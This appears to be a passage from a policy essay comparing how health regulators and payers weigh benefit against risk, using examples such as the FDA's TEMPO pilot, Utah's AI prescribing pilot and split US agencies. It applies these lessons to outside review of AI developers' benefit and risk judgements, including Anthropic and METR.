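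The FDA's TEMPO pilot, which opened in January 2026, goes further. It lets up to about 40 companies supply digital health devices to Medicare patients before the FDA has authorised them, provided the devices pose no serious risk. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, companies should provide data showing that the device is adequately safe and giving a "reasonable expectation" that it could help. They then collect results from patients and eventually apply for ordinary authorisation. The companies work within a Medicare programme called ACCESS, which pays for measurable improvements in health.

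In July, the FDA (2026) announced the first participant, a programme from the glucose-monitor company Dexcom. Another is Limbic's Unpacked, in which an AI voice gives therapy for depression over the telephone under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes the best public evidence for Unpacked. In a randomised study, 227 volunteers had a single session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model with Limbic's controls around it. Clinicians then scored the transcripts for skill without knowing which was which. Limbic's version averaged 4.5, against 3.2 for the ordinary models, and did better than the human therapists. These scores measure skill in one session, so they don't show whether patients recover.

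TEMPO could help fill that gap, because companies must report how patients do. But the FDA's list of what to submit, which includes performance goals and a statistical plan, doesn't mention a comparison group, and some patients would improve anyway, as with the diabetes apps. A company may also end up measuring its own success. Cadence, another participant, makes software that helps manage high blood pressure. It plans to report on safety and patient outcomes, according to MedTech Dive. Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* notes that Cadence also provides the care and employs the clinicians.

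Utah's prescribing pilots mainly test safety. In October 2026 the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments from a short list, as *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. If the doctors find no mistakes among the first 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without a mistake, it could be as high as about 0.6%. This is a sensible way to introduce a low-risk service, but checking prescriptions can't show whether more patients get rid of their acne than if they had seen a doctor.

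### Bringing the two judgements together

Governments have also tried to shorten the wait by coordinating the regulator and the payer. The simplest way is for the payer to cover whatever the regulator approves. In January 2021, Medicare issued a rule giving four years of automatic coverage to any device that the FDA had authorised and designated a "breakthrough", as *The Need for Accelerated Medicare Coverage of Innovative Technologies* (2022) describes. Medicare repealed the rule that November, before it took effect.

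The main reasons for the repeal, according to *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices*, were a lack of evidence about Medicare patients and possible unknown risks to them. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute in California, opposed it, arguing that patients and doctors could judge a device for themselves. But other people would have paid for the device, and often no study would have included anyone of the patient's age.

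A gentler approach is for the two agencies to look at the same evidence at the same time. An American scheme called Parallel Review offered this, but by December 2024 it had received 97 requests and only two devices had completed it, according to RAPS's *FDA, CMS propose new parallel review pathway for breakthrough devices*.

In August 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed a replacement in *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway* (2026), known as RAPID. The FDA and Medicare would agree with a company before its main trial on which results matter for Medicare patients. If the trial showed that the device improved patients' health, Medicare would publish a proposed coverage decision on the day the FDA authorised the device and aim to make it final within about 60 or 90 days, depending on the type of device. Medicare could still make payment conditional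 on further research, especially for riskier devices.

RAPID would remove much of the delay without merging the two judgements, because each agency would still answer its own question. Only companies that have not started their main trial can join, so the benefits are probably some years away. Meanwhile, Medicare has proposed that breakthrough devices should no longer qualify for certain additional hospital payments unless they show a substantial clinical improvement, according to Ropes & Gray's *CMS and FDA Propose Major Changes for Breakthrough Devices* (2026).

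Britain has taken a similar approach to medicines. In 2025 the government announced that the MHRA and NICE would run their assessments side by side and publish their decisions together. It expected this to bring new drugs to patients three to six months sooner. NICE can still turn down a drug that the MHRA has approved, as it did with lecanemab.

The FDA's national priority vouchers, also introduced in 2025, are more troubling. A company with a voucher can expect a decision on its drug in one or two months instead of ten to twelve, and one way to earn a voucher is to lower American prices. The legal standard for approval stays the same, but checking a trial for liver damage takes just as long when the drug's price is lower. Officials share evidence and a timetable under RAPID and the British scheme, whereas vouchers let a judgement about price affect how long the safety reviewers have.

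### What happened when governments split a regulator

People who want to keep safety certification separate often cite three American agencies that promoted an industry, or earned money from it, while also regulating its safety.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. By the early 1970s, some of its engineers complained that managers had dismissed their doubts about emergency cooling. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited most of the old regulatory staff and rules. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. Better operator training and proper emergency planning came after the accident, five years after the split.

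The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote aviation as well as to keep it safe. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, and Congress responded by rewriting the FAA's mandate to put safety first. The legislators' report explained that they mainly wanted to correct a public impression, and didn't intend to change how the agency was organised or what it did. Fatal crashes became much rarer over the next decade, but probably more because of better cockpit warnings and the sharing of safety data. Under the new mandate, the FAA still left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

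The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars from them and inspected their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the government split the agency into three so that the people inspecting rigs no longer worked for the people selling leases. It also hired more inspectors and made companies adopt formal safety programmes. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the reorganisation of the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

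Each reform dealt with a real conflict of interest, but it is hard to find an improvement that came from the separation itself. More inspectors, stricter rules and the shock of a disaster probably did more. Even a separate regulator depends on the company's engineers if it has too few of its own, as the FAA did with Boeing.

### Promoting an industry and appraising a product

These cases are also a poor guide to what happens when a safety regulator considers benefit, because none of the three agencies was appraising products. An appraiser has to be free to find no benefit, unlike a promoter, who looks for benefits to justify going ahead. The Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to promote the building of more reactors, and nobody at the Minerals Management Service had the job of comparing an oil well with the alternatives and judging whether it was worth drilling.

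Since 1962, the FDA has judged whether drugs work, and Peltzman complained that this had made it too cautious. A duty to judge benefit gives a regulator another reason to refuse a product, while a duty to help an industry grow gives it a reason to approve one.

A regulator that weighs benefits can still slide into promoting what it regulates. FDA staff worked so closely with Biogen on its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab that a congressional investigation in 2022 called the approval process "rife with irregularities". In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power to society. If the NRC must now work out what those benefits are, it has become something of an appraiser, but if it is merely supposed to approve more reactors, it has gone part of the way back to the Atomic Energy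 Commission, which both regulated and promoted nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.

People who write risk management standards face a similar choice. General standards cover opportunities as well as harms, while safety standards cover only harms. Ziosi and colleagues rely mainly on a safety standard in their work on frontier AI because they think protecting people should come first. Using a safety standard keeps the promoter's enthusiasm out of the assessment, but somebody must still decide how much harm is acceptable.

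An appraiser can also be biased against a product, particularly if it has to pay for it. The German insurers who want to end provisional listing would save money if it ended. Germany deals with this by letting BfArM judge whether an app helps, while insurers and the maker negotiate the price. An arbitration panel sets the price if they can't agree. A government appraising AI tutors or hiring software could divide the work the same way, so that neither the seller nor the buyer decides whether the product helps.

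### Who checks the developers

An AI developer has a stronger conflict of interest than any of these agencies. Anthropic, for example, builds and sells its models, rates their risks, and decides whether their benefits outweigh those risks.

Anthropic does correct its mistakes. In August 2026 it raised the risk rating in its February report, which had overlooked platforms where about 50,000 contractors used its models without biological safeguards, according to The Next Web. Anthropic also had one of its own models review the August report, and published the model's criticism that one section was more reassuring than the evidence justified. That was unusually open, but neither the company nor its model is an outside reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to demand an external audit but had not used it.

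Outsiders have since gained more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR and three other organisations that will work inside the company within agreed limits. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

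These reviewers examine risk. No outside reviewer appears to check whether the benefits are as large as the developer believes. METR could be a good candidate, since it has already run trials of how much time AI saves programmers, but it would need a clearer claim to test than "keeping Anthropic at the front of the industry".

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin considered a similar problem in the 1990s. American health insurers, many of them private companies, were deciding which treatments to cover, and people disagreed too deeply about values for any formula to settle the choice. Daniels and Sabin proposed four conditions that would make such decisions fair even to those who lost out. The decision-maker should publish its reasons. Fair-minded people should be able to accept those reasons as relevant. People should be able to challenge a decision and have it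 revised when new evidence appears. Someone should make sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

| Condition | NICE | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Publishes the evidence and the committee's reasoning, apart from confidential data | Publishes risk reports, with some passages removed |
| Relevant reasons | Health gained for the money, and fairness between patients | Mainly what the company can do if it stays at the front |
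| Challenge and revision | Companies and patient groups can comment on drafts and appeal against decisions on medicines | Corrects its own reports, but outsiders have no right of appeal |
| Enforcement | Courts can review its decisions | Its own executives, board and trust; California can fine it for false statements about catastrophic risk |

Anthropic does best on publishing its reasons and worst on letting people challenge them. Those reasons are open to dispute. An investor may well think Anthropic's market position should count in favour of releasing a model. Someone who never uses the model but would suffer if it caused a catastrophe could fairly ask why market position should count at all.

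Daniels and Sabin's four conditions don't determine how much benefit would justify a given risk, and a body that met them all could still make a bad decision. The conditions make mistakes easier to find, but they also bring back some of the delay. NICE took ten months to get from its first draft on lecanemab to its final one, and then had to hear appeals. AI developers often replace a model in less time. An appeal would therefore be more useful against the developer's general reasoning about benefit, which carries over from one model to the next.
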